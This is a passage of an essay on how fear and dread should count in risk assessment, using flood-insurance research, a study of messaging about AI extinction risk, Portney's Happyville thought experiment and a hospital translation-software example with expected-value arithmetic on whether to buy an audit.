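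### When people feel too little

People can also feel too little dread. Sunstein describes research in which Slovic found that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. They feel calm because they have no recent flood to remember, though the danger may not have changed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that something similar happens with warnings that AI could cause human extinction. They say that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They cite the very low number of internet searches for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists signed public statements, as evidence that the warnings hadn't worked.

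A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people, and the top one might move hardly anybody. Nobody in the test had to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications and want to know what mobilises people, which is a different question from what is dangerous. Their results are also a year old, and the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 suggests that the idea does now worry people, whether or not they act on it.

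The fear-of-death explanation is the weakest of the three. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world when reminded that they will die. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and did not find the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention an exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and did affect public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, but the film also showed many deaths, so their reply suggests that AI differs because it is unfamiliar, rather than because it reminds people of death.

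If people are calm about an AI catastrophe because it is unfamiliar, they would be calm whether or not one was coming. Like the infected woman's fear of sunlight, their calm would then not be evidence about the danger, so an assessor shouldn't lower a risk estimate because of it.

The success of messages about jobs is also a poor measure of risk. In focus groups, people who worried about AI and work often talked about respect and being replaceable. A campaign could therefore persuade them by appealing to their sense of status, even in a town where no one was about to lose a job.

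### Evidence, a reason to look, and a cost

An assessor can treat dread as evidence of how likely a harm is, as a reason to investigate, and as a burden on the people who feel it. People who argue about whether to "take fears seriously" often have different approaches in mind. For the translator's dread, an assessor might make these entries.

| Use of the dread | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence of probability | None to add: the estimate of 5% already includes the dropped "not", and hurt pride says nothing about dosing |
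| Reason to investigate | Find out whether an update reaches every hospital at once and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Cost | The translator sleeps badly, and some patients who share her dread refuse the program's sheets |

Dread can justify an investigation without making the harm likely. Suppose the hospital can buy a €10,000 audit that would certainly find a serious fault in time to fix it, and an undetected fault would do €150,000 of harm. If the estimated chance of a fault is 5%, the audit prevents €7,500 of harm on average, which is less than its price. If informative dread raises the estimate to 9.5%, the audit prevents €14,250 of harm on average, and the hospital should pay for it even though the audit will probably find nothing. Nearly worthless dread raises the estimate only to 5.3% and the average harm prevented to €7,950, so the audit still isn't worth buying.

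The assessor can also use dread to decide what to check. A phone call to the company could settle whether one bad update would reach all hospitals on the same day, as the translator fears. A check that easy is worth making on a slight suspicion. If the company releases updates to one hospital at a time and can withdraw them within the hour, the assessor should lower the estimate for that harm, and shouldn't raise it again just because the translator is still horrified.

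Her lost sleep harms her even if the program is perfectly safe. The economist Paul Portney posed the problem in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). Every resident of an imaginary town believes that a natural substance in the water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The ten best risk assessors in the world are confident that it is harmless, but the residents don't believe them. Removing the substance would relieve real distress, but it would also use money that could have prevented real cancers and give anyone seeking funding a reason to frighten people.

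Happyville should count its residents' distress as a harm with its own value, separate from that of cancer cases. The town should then look for the cheapest way to relieve that distress, which may have nothing to do with the water. Slovic would give the residents a real share in the decision, partly because they distrust officials. Sunstein fears that wide participation in technical questions would only spread the alarm.

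The hospital can avoid some of this dispute by letting patients choose between the program's sheet and a call from a human translator. Frightened patients would then have an alternative to the English sheet, and nobody would be given the program's sheet without being asked. The choice would not make the program's sheets more accurate, so the pharmacist would still need to read them.
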